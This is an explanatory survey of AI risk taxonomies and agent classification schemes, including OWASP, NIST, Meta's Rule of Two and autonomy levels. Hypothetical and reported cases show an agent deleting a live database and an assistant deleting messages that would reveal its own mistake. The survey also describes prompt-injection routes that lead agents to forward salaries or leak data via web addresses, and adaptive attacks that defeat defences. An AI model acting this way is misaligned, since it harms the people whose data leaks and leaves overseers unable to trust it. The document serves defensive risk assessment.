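The best-known early lists of harms covered models that could only produce text. Some current lists also cover agents, and a familiar harm can look quite different once a system can act.

### Two early lists

In December 2021, DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published one of the most thorough early lists, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). It describes 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic language, information hazards such as leaks of private data, misinformation, malicious use, harms from how people interact with chatbots, and wider effects on jobs, access and the environment. The team collected risks from research in fields such as AI ethics, AI safety and linguistics, from civil society organisations and from news reports, and added others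 from their own experience. They marked each risk as already observed or only anticipated.

For each area, they described the mechanism separately from the harm. With misinformation, for example, the mechanism is a model that assigns high probability to false statements, and the harm might be to a patient who follows bad medical advice. Knowing the mechanism can suggest a remedy. A model may reveal personal data because its training text contained that data, so the developer can remove such data before training.

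The list reflects what models could do in summer 2021, when the researchers finished it. They left out models that combine language with vision or robotics, risks that depend on a specific application, and abilities they expected to be several years away. In all their examples, a person types a prompt and the model replies. Most of the harm comes from people reading, believing or misusing the text. None of the 21 risks involves a model that sends a message or deletes a file by itself.

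By January 2024, some chatbots could search the web and run code. In *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted risks by the part of the system where they arise. They identified 12 risks and divided them into 44 narrower topics.

| Part of the system | What it includes | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's prompt and any filters on it | Unsafe requests; prompts that attack the system |
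| Model | The training data and the trained network | Privacy leaks; toxicity and bias; made-up information; attacks on the model |
| Toolchain | Development software, hardware and external tools | Security flaws in each of these |
| Output | The final response and any filters on it | Harmful content; untruthful content; unhelpful uses |

This arrangement helps engineers find what to fix. Cui and colleagues trace a single privacy leak to a prompt designed to extract the data, a model that memorised it, and a flaw in a tool. They also mention that ChatGPT leaked users' chat histories because of a flaw in an open-source software library, which further training of the model would not have fixed.

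The scheme still doesn't fit agents very well. It treats tools mainly as a source of security flaws, and output as content that a filter can check before the user receives it. The office assistant may send an email before it gives the employee its final response, so a filter on that response would be too late to stop the email.

### Three current lists

The largest current collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that combines existing lists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI risk repository* how they built it. Their searches produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using machine learning to find the most relevant ones first, then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended another 122 documents, and the researchers kept 31. The resulting 74 documents contain 1,725 risks.

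The researchers classified the risks with two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI system caused the problem, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The first six domains closely resemble the six areas used by Weidinger and colleagues. The seventh covers failures and limitations of AI systems, including dangerous capabilities and "multi-agent risks", which arise when AI agents interact.

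The repository grew from about 770 entries in August 2024 to 1,725 in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). There are fewer distinct risks than entries, because the same risk is entered again each time another document includes it. The coverage figures are more informative. On average, the documents covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most complete covered 20. Only 7% included multi-agent risks.

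OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security flaws in web applications, published a much narrower list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026, which covers only security risks and only agents. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 contributors helped produce it, after more than a year of research and review. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, write that "these are not theoretical risks", although they name an incident for only six of the ten. Their example of "rogue agents" is the company Replit's coding agent, which deleted a customer's live database.

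Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, published the third version of its risk taxonomy in July 2026. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) describe 70 risks in ten categories, including "Agentic AI". They drew on audits of more than 50 systems, and they split a risk if testing it would take two different methods and merged risks that auditors would always test together. Eticas has published only 32 of the 70 risks, so outsiders can't fully check how well this worked.

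### How well other frameworks cover agents

Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared the eight categories that Eticas has made public with 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. For each category and framework, they recorded the closest match they found for any risk in the category. Eticas's own auditors did the matching by hand, and the researchers call the results tentative. The table counts the matches for four of the categories.

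| Eticas category | Close or exact match | Weaker match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and confidentiality | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Agentic AI | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Environmental impact | 4 | 0 | 14 |

The five close matches for agents include OWASP's list and two other frameworks written specifically for agents. The EU's AI Act and NIST's general risk management framework have only weaker matches. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say this is because governments and standards bodies take years to agree on a text, while agents came into wide use in about 18 months.

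This explanation is plausible, but the count of 11 frameworks without a match makes the gap look larger than it is. Four of the 11 are engineering standards on transparency, privacy, bias and explainable AI, and another is a vocabulary for data protection, so there is no reason to expect these five to cover agents. The MIT repository is also counted as having no match, even though its multi-agent subdomain closely resembles a group of risks in Eticas's agentic category. Both include failures that spread from one agent to another. If we add that match and remove the five specialised documents, six of the remaining 13 frameworks have a close match, two have a weak one and five have none.

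Eticas sells audits, so it also has a commercial interest in finding that existing rules are inadequate for agents. The researchers disclose this interest, but it would help if someone outside the company repeated the comparison. Even where the comparison found no match, a law's general duties may still apply to agents.

### One harm in several lists: a leaked salary

An employee's mailbox might contain a message with a colleague's salary and home address. Weidinger and colleagues connect leaks of such private information to training data. A text model might reveal the salary if the message was in that data, or if the model could infer the figure from other information there. The natural remedy is to clean the data before training.

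Galdon Clavell and colleagues also consider data that reaches the model later, as part of its input. They use published results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers put email addresses into the model's input and tried to make it reveal them. The model revealed none when the prompt contained no examples of such a leak, 51% when it contained one example and 84% when it contained three. Eticas bases its grade on the worst result, because an average of 45% would hide how easily the protection failed. It uses stricter thresholds for data memorised in training, because users can't know what a model has memorised. A 30% leak rate is enough for the highest severity rating there, compared with 60% for data in the input.

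The office assistant can also leak private information that it reads while working. It may have a good reason to open the message about the salary, perhaps to answer a question about payroll, but then include the salary in an email to someone outside the company. This can happen even if the model's parameters contain no personal data, so cleaning the training text wouldn't prevent it. The company could limit which messages the assistant can open and which addresses it can write to.

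Testers also need to check the assistant's outgoing emails and search queries, since both can carry private data. If they check only the reply that the employee sees, an assistant that emails the salary to a stranger and then writes "Done" will have a measured leak rate of 0%.

OWASP's lists reflect this change. "Sensitive information disclosure" was second on OWASP's 2025 list for applications that use language models, but the agentic list has no such entry. Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention leaks under "agent goal hijack", the entry that covers prompt injection, so the leak appears under the event that started it. This suits a security team trying to stop attackers, but a data protection officer looking for privacy risks could easily miss the leaks.

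The MIT repository has a subdomain for privacy harms. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines it broadly enough to include "unexpected or unauthorized sharing of data", whether the system shares the data in a reply or by email. The next subdomain covers security flaws that lead to privacy breaches, so a leak caused by an attacker's hidden instructions belongs in both.

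### Coverage, overlap and likelihood

Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist when reviewing a new product, which is probably the best use of a long list. A team that relied on an average document from the Slattery review would consider only a third of the subdomains, and might never ask what happens when its agent deals with another company's agent.

Shared headings also let researchers compare different kinds of records. The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs an incident tracker that sorts reported incidents by risk domain. Its researchers have worked with CSET to classify more than 1,000 laws and other governance documents by the risks they cover, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). Comparing the two sets of records could reveal harms that people often report but few laws address.

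Overlapping categories make such comparisons less reliable. One person might record the leaked salary under privacy and another under security, so an apparent rise in security incidents could come from a change in who sorts the reports. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their domains overlap and that they haven't tested whether outsiders would classify new risks consistently.

Many lists also mix causes with effects. Galdon Clavell and colleagues object to lists that put biased training data, discriminatory outcomes and a lack of diversity among developers side by side, although the three could be part of one chain of events. The repository's subdomains have the same problem. "Competitive dynamics" covers companies that release unsafe products because they are racing each other, but any harm from those products would also belong under another heading.

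The people who make these lists have reasonable replies. The repository's causal taxonomy at least separates who caused a problem from the type of harm, and Eticas lists each risk's mechanisms separately from the risk. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also argue that no single list can serve researchers, developers, lawmakers and auditors equally well, so some duplication is useful.

A more serious objection is that most lists don't show how likely each harm is. Slattery and colleagues accept this limitation and call for further work on likelihood and severity. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate the repository's 24 subdomains. The experts gave estimates over three rounds and could revise them after reading each other's reasons. For 18 of the subdomains, they put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at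 10% or more if governments and companies take no further measures. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, falling to about 12% with practical, cost-effective measures.

These numbers are averages of what experts believe, and nobody has checked them against how often such events occur. They can't be added together, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The estimates may help a government decide which risks to work on first, but they are much less useful to a company that wants to know how often its AI office assistant will send a salary to the wrong person.

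### Applying the OWASP list to the office assistant

OWASP's agentic list is the best of the three for a first review of the office assistant because it focuses on what can go wrong when a system acts. The examples below are hypothetical.

| OWASP entry | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in a supplier's email makes the assistant forward salary records |
| Tool misuse | The assistant sends a confidential contract to every client in the address book |
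| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone steals the assistant's login and reads the mailbox |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to the web search tool contains malicious code |
| Unexpected code execution | The assistant runs a harmful program hidden in an attachment |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false bank account number in the assistant's notes ends up in later emails |
| Insecure communication between agents | A fake message from a supplier's agent changes an agreed price |
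| Cascading failures | A wrong invoice total spreads to the accounts and then to the budget |
| Exploitation of human trust | A convincing explanation persuades an employee to approve a fraudulent invoice |
| Rogue agents | The assistant deletes messages that would reveal its own mistake |

Some entries matter more than others. Other agents pose a risk only if the company connects the assistant to them, and false notes can affect later tasks only if the assistant keeps them between tasks. Mailbox access deserves attention first because it makes several of the other problems worse. Requiring a person to approve each external email would block some of these routes, but an employee who trusts the assistant's explanations may still approve a harmful email.

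The list works less well for ordinary mistakes. Suppose the assistant answers a supplier and leaves an internal discussion of salaries at the bottom of the email. No attacker is involved, and "tool misuse" describes the mistake only roughly. If the company also uses the assistant to sort job applications, unfair treatment of applicants is a serious risk that the OWASP list doesn't cover. The MIT repository's 24 subdomains would be a useful second check.

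The company still has to estimate how likely each problem is. Suppose the assistant sends 200 external emails a week, or about 10,400 a year, and staff check a random sample of 300 without finding a leak. If 1% of all the emails contained private information, the chance of such a clean sample would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

The sample is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but a rate just under 1% would still mean about 100 leaks a year. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, or about ten leaks a year, staff would have to check about 3,000 emails and find no leaks.

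Sampling of this kind measures accidents but reveals little about goal hijacking, because an attacker may send only one malicious email and can choose when to send it. To assess that risk, the company needs to send the assistant test emails designed to take it over.

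## Classification by tools and capabilities: NIST and Singapore

Hidden instructions in an email can do much more harm if the assistant reading it can open salary records and write to strangers than if it can only write summaries for its user. Two government bodies have proposed ways of classifying agents by what they can do. NIST starts with the tools connected to a model, while GovTech Singapore, the Singapore government's technology agency, starts with the actions those tools allow.

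### NIST's seven ways to sort tools

NIST published two tool taxonomies in August 2025, based on a workshop with about 140 experts that January. Developers could use a shared vocabulary to tell customers what an agent's tools can do, and outsiders could use the same terms to report flaws. According to NIST, nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive taxonomy of agent tools.

The participants suggested seven ways of sorting tools. The last column applies each of them to a tool that sends email.

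| Approach | Question | Answer for an email tool |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What does the tool let the agent do? | Write to people |
| Access | Can it reach outside resources or change anything? | Yes, both |
| Risk | How severe is the possible harm, and can anyone undo it? | Nobody can reliably recall a sent message |
| Reliability | Does the tool work consistently, and does the model use it consistently? | The mail server rarely fails, but the model may choose the wrong address |
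| Modality | What form does its use take? | Text and attachments |
| Monitoring | How easily can people observe its effects? | The server can log every message |
| Autonomy | How far can the agent use it without the user? | It depends on who approves messages |

Several of these answers depend on more than the tool. For example, the same email tool is riskier in a hospital than in a test environment. NIST didn't choose one approach, and some participants thought combining several would work best.

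One of NIST's two taxonomies sorts tools by function. Perception tools bring in information from sources such as databases, search engines and microphones. Reasoning tools, such as planning software, calculators and memory, help the model work on a problem. Action tools affect the outside world. NIST divides these into logins and digital wallets, computer use, running code, software such as calendars, physical devices such as robot arms, contact with people, and contact with other agents.

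A developer can use this list to state which actions its agent can take and which it has blocked. But the boundary between perception and action is not always clear. For example, a web search counts as perception, even though every query also sends text to someone else's server.

### Permissions and environments

The other taxonomy is a grid. Its columns show how much a tool can change, and its rows show whether the agent works only with material its operator trusts. NIST gives an example for each combination.

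| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Looking up documents in a chosen collection | Using one application | Coding agent in a trusted code repository |
| Untrusted | Deep research on the web | Browser use | Computer use |

"Write" here means changing anything, such as a file, a booking or a setting. An agent with constrained write access can make only some changes, such as adding events to a calendar, while one that controls the whole computer can do almost anything its user can. NIST suggests that organisations add finer levels of permission or trust where needed.

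The columns matter even without an attack, because an agent that can't change files can't delete them by mistake. The rows matter mainly because of prompt injection.

### Prompt injection

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model can't reliably distinguish which of them it should follow. An attacker only needs a way to put text or an image where the agent will read it, not access to the company's computers.

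Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a website runs text typed by a visitor as a database command. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, where the user is the attacker. A company that trusts its staff may not worry much about jailbreaks, but it still has to worry about prompt injection, because the attackers are outsiders.

Some companies sell filters that look for injected instructions. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch, say, 95% of attacks, because attackers can keep trying. If a filter catches each message with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 messages gets through is

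$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The model might still ignore a message that gets past the filter, but the company would be relying on the model alone.

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks that adapted to each defence over many attempts succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, according to Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Human attackers in a competition with 500 participants defeated all 12. These results are a good reason to distrust any defence that its developers have tested only on a fixed list of attacks, though they don't show how well the newest models resist attacks.

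This makes the bottom row of NIST's grid more dangerous than the top one. An attacker can't easily reach an agent that reads only documents the company wrote, but can reach one that uses a computer in an untrusted environment, and that agent can do a lot once hijacked.

The grid leaves out whether the agent can read anything secret. A deep research agent that reads only public web pages has little to leak. If a company also connects it to internal files, an attacker could make the agent leak text from those files by including it in a web address that the agent requests, even though all its tools are still "read only".

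### The lethal trifecta and the rule of two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into finding private data and sending it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack, because the agent then has no private data to steal, can't receive the attacker's instructions or can't send the data out.

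The risk of a new tool therefore depends on the tools an agent already has. Email access is an obvious way for an agent to end up with all three capabilities, since anyone can write to the mailbox. A single tool can also supply all three. One connector for GitHub, a site where people store and share code, could read public comments, open private code and publish changes containing that code.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people found such weaknesses between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The companies fixed most of them quickly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leak. But users can recreate the problem by connecting tools from several companies, and then no single company can fix it.

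Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea to attacks other than data theft. It replaces "a way to send data out" with the ability to communicate externally or change anything, and "private data" with private data or sensitive systems. An agent may have at most two of the three properties in one session, which ends when the agent restarts with an empty context window. If a task needs all three, the agent must have human supervision or some other reliable check.

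Meta gives three ways to make an email assistant follow the rule:

- It reads messages only from trusted senders.
- It has no access to real private data or sensitive systems.
- It sends messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

An agent can also change its permissions during a session. For example, it might search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

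In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, presented the rule as a minimum standard in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that replies to email automatically, and concludes that nobody should allow it to accept messages without security checks, have unrestricted access to sensitive information and act by itself at the same time.

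The AEPD's version is stricter than Meta's about which actions need human supervision. Under Meta's rule, an agent that reads untrusted messages and private data could still write to trusted colleagues without approval. The AEPD would require human supervision of any action with an effect inside or outside the organisation, and it counts changes to the agent's long-term memory as actions. Including memory changes matters because Meta's rule applies to one session at a time. An instruction that an agent saves to memory in one session could take effect in another, when the agent has different permissions.

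The AEPD points out that the rule covers only security. Data protection law also requires an organisation to make sure that an agent uses accurate data and no more of it than the task needs.

### Harm that the rule allows

An agent without access to private data can still do damage. Willison first praised Meta's rule, then added a correction because Meta's diagram labels the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as "safe". Hidden text on a web page might make such an agent send a thousand fraudulent emails from a company's address. Meta wrote that an attack on an email assistant without sensitive access would have "no meaningful impact". That claim is reasonable for Meta's example of an agent in a test environment, but not for an agent that can email real customers.

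An agent that can't take any action can still mislead its user. For example, it might read a supplier's email containing hidden instructions and tell an employee that the supplier has a new bank account. The employee then sends the payment to that account. Meta classes false information in a reply as a less serious result of prompt injection, but in an accounts department it could be as costly as a data leak.

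An agent that reads only trusted material may still delete the wrong database by mistake, and Meta says the rule isn't meant to prevent such errors. Material that seems trusted may also come from an attacker who has stolen a trusted sender's account. The rule requires human approval for agents with all three properties, but this safeguard fails if the employee clicks "approve" without reading the draft.

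### Singapore's capability framework

GovTech Singapore's responsible AI team first published its Agentic Risk and Capability Framework online in July 2025. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a longer account published that December, defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has. By this definition, an assistant loses a capability when the company disconnects its web search, even though the model hasn't changed. This is close to what Sharkey and colleagues call a contextual capability.

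GovTech argues for classifying capabilities instead of tools because tools are numerous and change quickly. It names four products that all let an agent search the web. Separate rules for each would soon be out of date and might contradict each other. The paper also argues that people without technical training find it easier to think about risks from actions.

| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning; delegating to other agents; choosing tools |
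| Interaction | Conversation; images, audio and video; official communication; business transactions; web search; computer use; other software interfaces |
| Operational | Running code; managing files and data; managing computer systems |

The current online version, GovTech Singapore's *Elements of agentic systems*, combines conversation with images, audio and video. It also defines "official communication" as sending messages that formally represent an organisation without prior human approval. An agent can therefore lose this capability when the company adds an approval step, even if its tools stay the same. This definition mixes capability with autonomy, which NIST lists separately.

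A company identifies the risks of a capability by asking how it could fail and what harm would follow. The framework lists three kinds of failure: the agent makes an error, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. It also lists nine kinds of harm, including data breaches and the spread of false information. For web search, an outsider could manipulate the agent through prompt injection on a malicious website. The recommended safeguards include filtering the input for injected instructions, neutralising special characters in web text, and using a structured search service instead of copying whole pages.

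The company then rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and adds safeguards if both ratings reach its thresholds. GovTech works through two invented examples.

| | Research agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Searches the web and writes reports | Builds simple web apps and deploys them for testing |
| Minimum impact rating | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum likelihood rating | 4 | 3 |
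| Risks considered | 38 | 48 |
| Risks that need safeguards | 10 | 25 |

The coding agent has more capabilities, but part of the difference comes from its lower threshold. A risk rated 3 for both impact and likelihood would need safeguards in the coding agent but not in the research agent. The counts may also come from another version of the framework, because the paper's draft risk register lists only 46 risks, fewer than the paper counts for the coding agent.

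### Tools or capabilities?

Tools are easier to check than capabilities, because a company can list the tools connected to an agent, look up their permissions and log every call. If something goes wrong, the company can name the tool in its incident report. Capabilities are a better basis for general rules, because a rule about web search still applies when the company changes its search provider.

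Both approaches can miss dangerous combinations if a company considers each item separately. GovTech's paper acknowledges that two capabilities may create a risk together, but treats this as a residual risk, one that may remain after the company has added safeguards. Its register lists prompt injection separately under web search, computer use and file management, so a company could address each entry and still have an agent with all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

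The register's priorities make this more likely. It requires filters for prompt injection, even though adaptive attacks got past most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested. Giving agents only the sensitive data they strictly need is just a "best practice" for high-risk systems. The register does require human approval for communications on sensitive matters, which would stop some data theft, but only if someone recognises that the message is sensitive.

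There is little evidence that either scheme reduces harm. NIST presents no test of its taxonomies, and GovTech's paper says that its scheme has not yet been evaluated empirically. GovTech does cite studies or incidents as evidence for the risks it lists. For example, *Capability Risks*, an earlier version of the list, supports the risk of inaccurate promises to the public with a news story about a chatbot that sold new Chevrolets for $1. Such cases show that the risks are real, but not that sorting by capability finds more of them than another method.

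Organisations do use these ideas, however. Singapore's national guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), refers companies to GovTech's framework for a fuller list of safeguards. It also describes agents whose designers have restricted one or more parts of the trifecta:

- Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has an agent that runs its payroll without receiving salaries or bank account numbers. Separate protected hardware holds the data and does the calculations.
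- At Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, employees check messages from outsiders before a public-facing agent receives them. The agent also gets a specially selected set of data.

GovTech, which is preparing AI assistants for about 150,000 public officers, has security rules that stop agents from emailing external recipients or deleting files, as Thian (2026) reports in *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents*. These accounts come from the organisations themselves and give no count of the attacks or mistakes the restrictions have prevented.

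Dayos, another company in IMDA's guidance, makes an IT support agent and classifies individual requests. It rated each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check it. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

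This is more precise than a label for the whole agent, because the same tool can do both harmless and dangerous things. But the ratings need care. Dayos classes password resets as low-risk and fully reversible. A company can reverse a reset, but if the agent gave the new password to an impostor, the company can't take back any data the impostor has already copied.

### The office assistant with and without web access

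The table shows how the two schemes classify the assistant's main functions. Sending email counts as constrained write access because the assistant can send messages but has no control over the rest of the mail system.

| Function | NIST type | NIST permission and environment | GovTech capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | Perception | Read only, untrusted | Web search |
| Reading the mailbox and attachments | Perception | Read only, untrusted | Managing files and data; images, audio and video |
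| Sending email | Action | Constrained write, untrusted | Official communication, unless a person approves each message |
| Running code in the sandbox | Action | Constrained write, trusted | Running code |

The mailbox is the hardest to classify. Anyone can send a message to it, including an attacker, so its contents can be as untrusted as an attacker's web page. But the mailbox belongs to the company, so an administrator might call it a trusted environment.

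If the company removes web access, the assistant loses one perception tool under NIST's functional scheme. Its row in the grid shouldn't change, because it still reads email from outsiders. But if the administrator has marked the mailbox as trusted, the whole assistant appears to move into the trusted row, and the company may wrongly conclude that prompt injection is no longer a concern.

Under GovTech's scheme, the assistant has nine of the 13 capabilities, assuming that it sends email without approval. Besides those in the table, it can plan, choose tools, hold a conversation and use the mailbox's software interface. These nine account for 20 of the 28 capability risks in the draft register. Removing web access leaves eight capabilities and 18 risks. This eliminates the risks from malicious or unreliable websites, but prompt injection through files and data remains.

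The trifecta gives a clearer answer. Let $P$ mean that the assistant can read private data, $W$ that it has web access, $M$ that it reads email from outsiders and $S$ that it can send email to them. Untrusted content can arrive through the web or email, and data can leave by the same two routes. With $\land$ for "and" and $\lor$ for "or", the assistant has the full trifecta if

$$P \land (W \lor M) \land (W \lor S)$$

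The table shows the result if the assistant keeps its access to private data and to email from outsiders.

| | Can email outsiders | Can't email outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Web access** | Full trifecta | Full trifecta |
| **No web access** | Full trifecta | No way to send data out |

To prevent data theft, the company has to both remove web access and block external email, because the assistant can send data out through either one, in a web request or in a reply to an attacker's email. The company also has to keep the sandbox offline and block links and images in the assistant's replies that could carry data to an outside server.

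A malicious email could still make the assistant send false payment details to a colleague. Meta's rule would let the assistant send that message by itself if the colleague is a trusted recipient, but the AEPD's version would require human supervision.

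## Classification by autonomy: the five-level proposal

Some schemes classify agents mainly by how much human involvement they require. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), from the University of Washington, propose one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Other researchers have since used their proposal in an index of commercial agents and in a risk-scoring scheme.

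### Five roles for the user

The five levels correspond to five user roles. Feng and colleagues illustrate them with one hypothetical agent, which keeps the same model, tools and computer throughout, and one request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level and user's role | What happens | Control the user must have | Example from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
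| 1. Operator | The user plans the work and searches for sources. The agent suggests queries and summarises reports on request | The agent acts only when the user asks or approves | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2. Collaborator | They divide up a shared plan. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data | Either can hand work to the other | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks which topics to explore further | The user can give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
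| 4. Approver | The agent does the work, but asks for passwords and for confirmation of important choices | The user approves consequential actions | Devin, a coding agent |
| 5. Observer | The agent produces the whole report while the user watches a log | The user can switch the agent off | The AI Scientist, an automated research system |

Neighbouring levels can look similar. A collaborator can edit the agent's work directly or take over, while a consultant can only pause the agent and request changes. A consultant might tell the agent what kind of report would be useful, whereas an approver only confirms or rejects the format the agent has chosen.

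A higher level isn't necessarily better. Feng and colleagues recommend the operator level for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the approver level for tasks with many minor decisions. They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

### Autonomy certificates

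Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent operates at the stated level and no higher. The certifying body would then run its own tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate if it later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment.

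Other developers could check an agent's certificate before connecting their own agents to it. For example, a group of only operator-level agents would be useless, because each would wait for instructions.

Most benchmarks can't determine an agent's level, because they measure only how well it does by itself. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI system stands by to help. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If its success rate is too low, the testers repeat the tasks with approvals, then with advice, and so on. If $s(\ell)$ is the success rate with the help typical of level $\ell$, and $T$ is the rate required to pass, the agent's level is

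$$L = \max\{\ell : s(\ell) \ge T\}$$

Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks alone, 75% with approvals and 85% with advice as well. The agent is at level 3. If the developer switches to a better model and the agent then succeeds on 82% of tasks alone, it moves to level 5, even though nobody has changed when it asks for help. The test therefore partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues want to measure separately from autonomy.

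The assessment could also assign a careless agent a reassuringly low level. An agent that deletes files without asking, and often deletes the wrong ones, would fail the first round and could be rated lower than a competent agent of the same design, even though it would still act without consulting its user once in use. Certifiers would need to record what an agent does without permission when it fails, as well as how much help it needs to succeed.

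### Is autonomy separate from capability?

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. This is possible, since a developer can make a very capable model ask for approval before every action or let a weak one run unattended.

Data on how people use agents offers some support. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines the length of turns in its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users could already have let the models work for longer. But turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a better model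 may finish the same task sooner.

People also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those who had reached 750. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention.

The model also affects an agent's level of autonomy. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A new model that asks less often could make an agent more autonomous even if the developer changed no settings. This is a problem for anyone who treats autonomy purely as a design choice, and for the EU's AI Act, which lists a model's level of autonomy among the factors for designating it as a systemic risk.

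### Approval without attention

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates alone don't show that users are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each coding session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the 116 that the check missed, the testers refused only six, so requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

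The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also promoting the automated check as a feature of its own product. Even so, someone who refuses only one dangerous command in seven has much less control than the word "approver" suggests.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default in Claude Code. If the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to manual approval. This arrangement doesn't fit any of the five levels well, because the user usually approves nothing, as at the observer level, but can still interrupt and redirect the agent.

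It also casts doubt on the idea that agents become riskier as users become less involved. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Some of this gap may come from differences between the people who chose each setting.

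### One product at several levels

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents. Feng also worked on the five-level proposal, so the index isn't an independent test of it. The index is based on public information and demonstrations rather than experiments.

Many products spanned several levels. Ordinary chat was at level 1, while a "deep research" function in the same product could be at levels 3 to 5. ChatGPT Agent ranged from level 2 to level 4. Someone might therefore ask a question and later order office supplies in the same window, without realising that the second request lets the system act on websites. Perplexity's Comet browser was at levels 4 to 5. Tools for building business agents were at levels 1 to 2 while a person set up the agent, but the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such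 as a new email.

A certificate with only the maximum level would put most of these products near the top of the scale and give little information about typical use. A level for each function would be more informative. Four agents in the index that can act by themselves had no documented way for users to stop them, although an off-switch is the only control that Feng and colleagues require even at level 5.

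### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions

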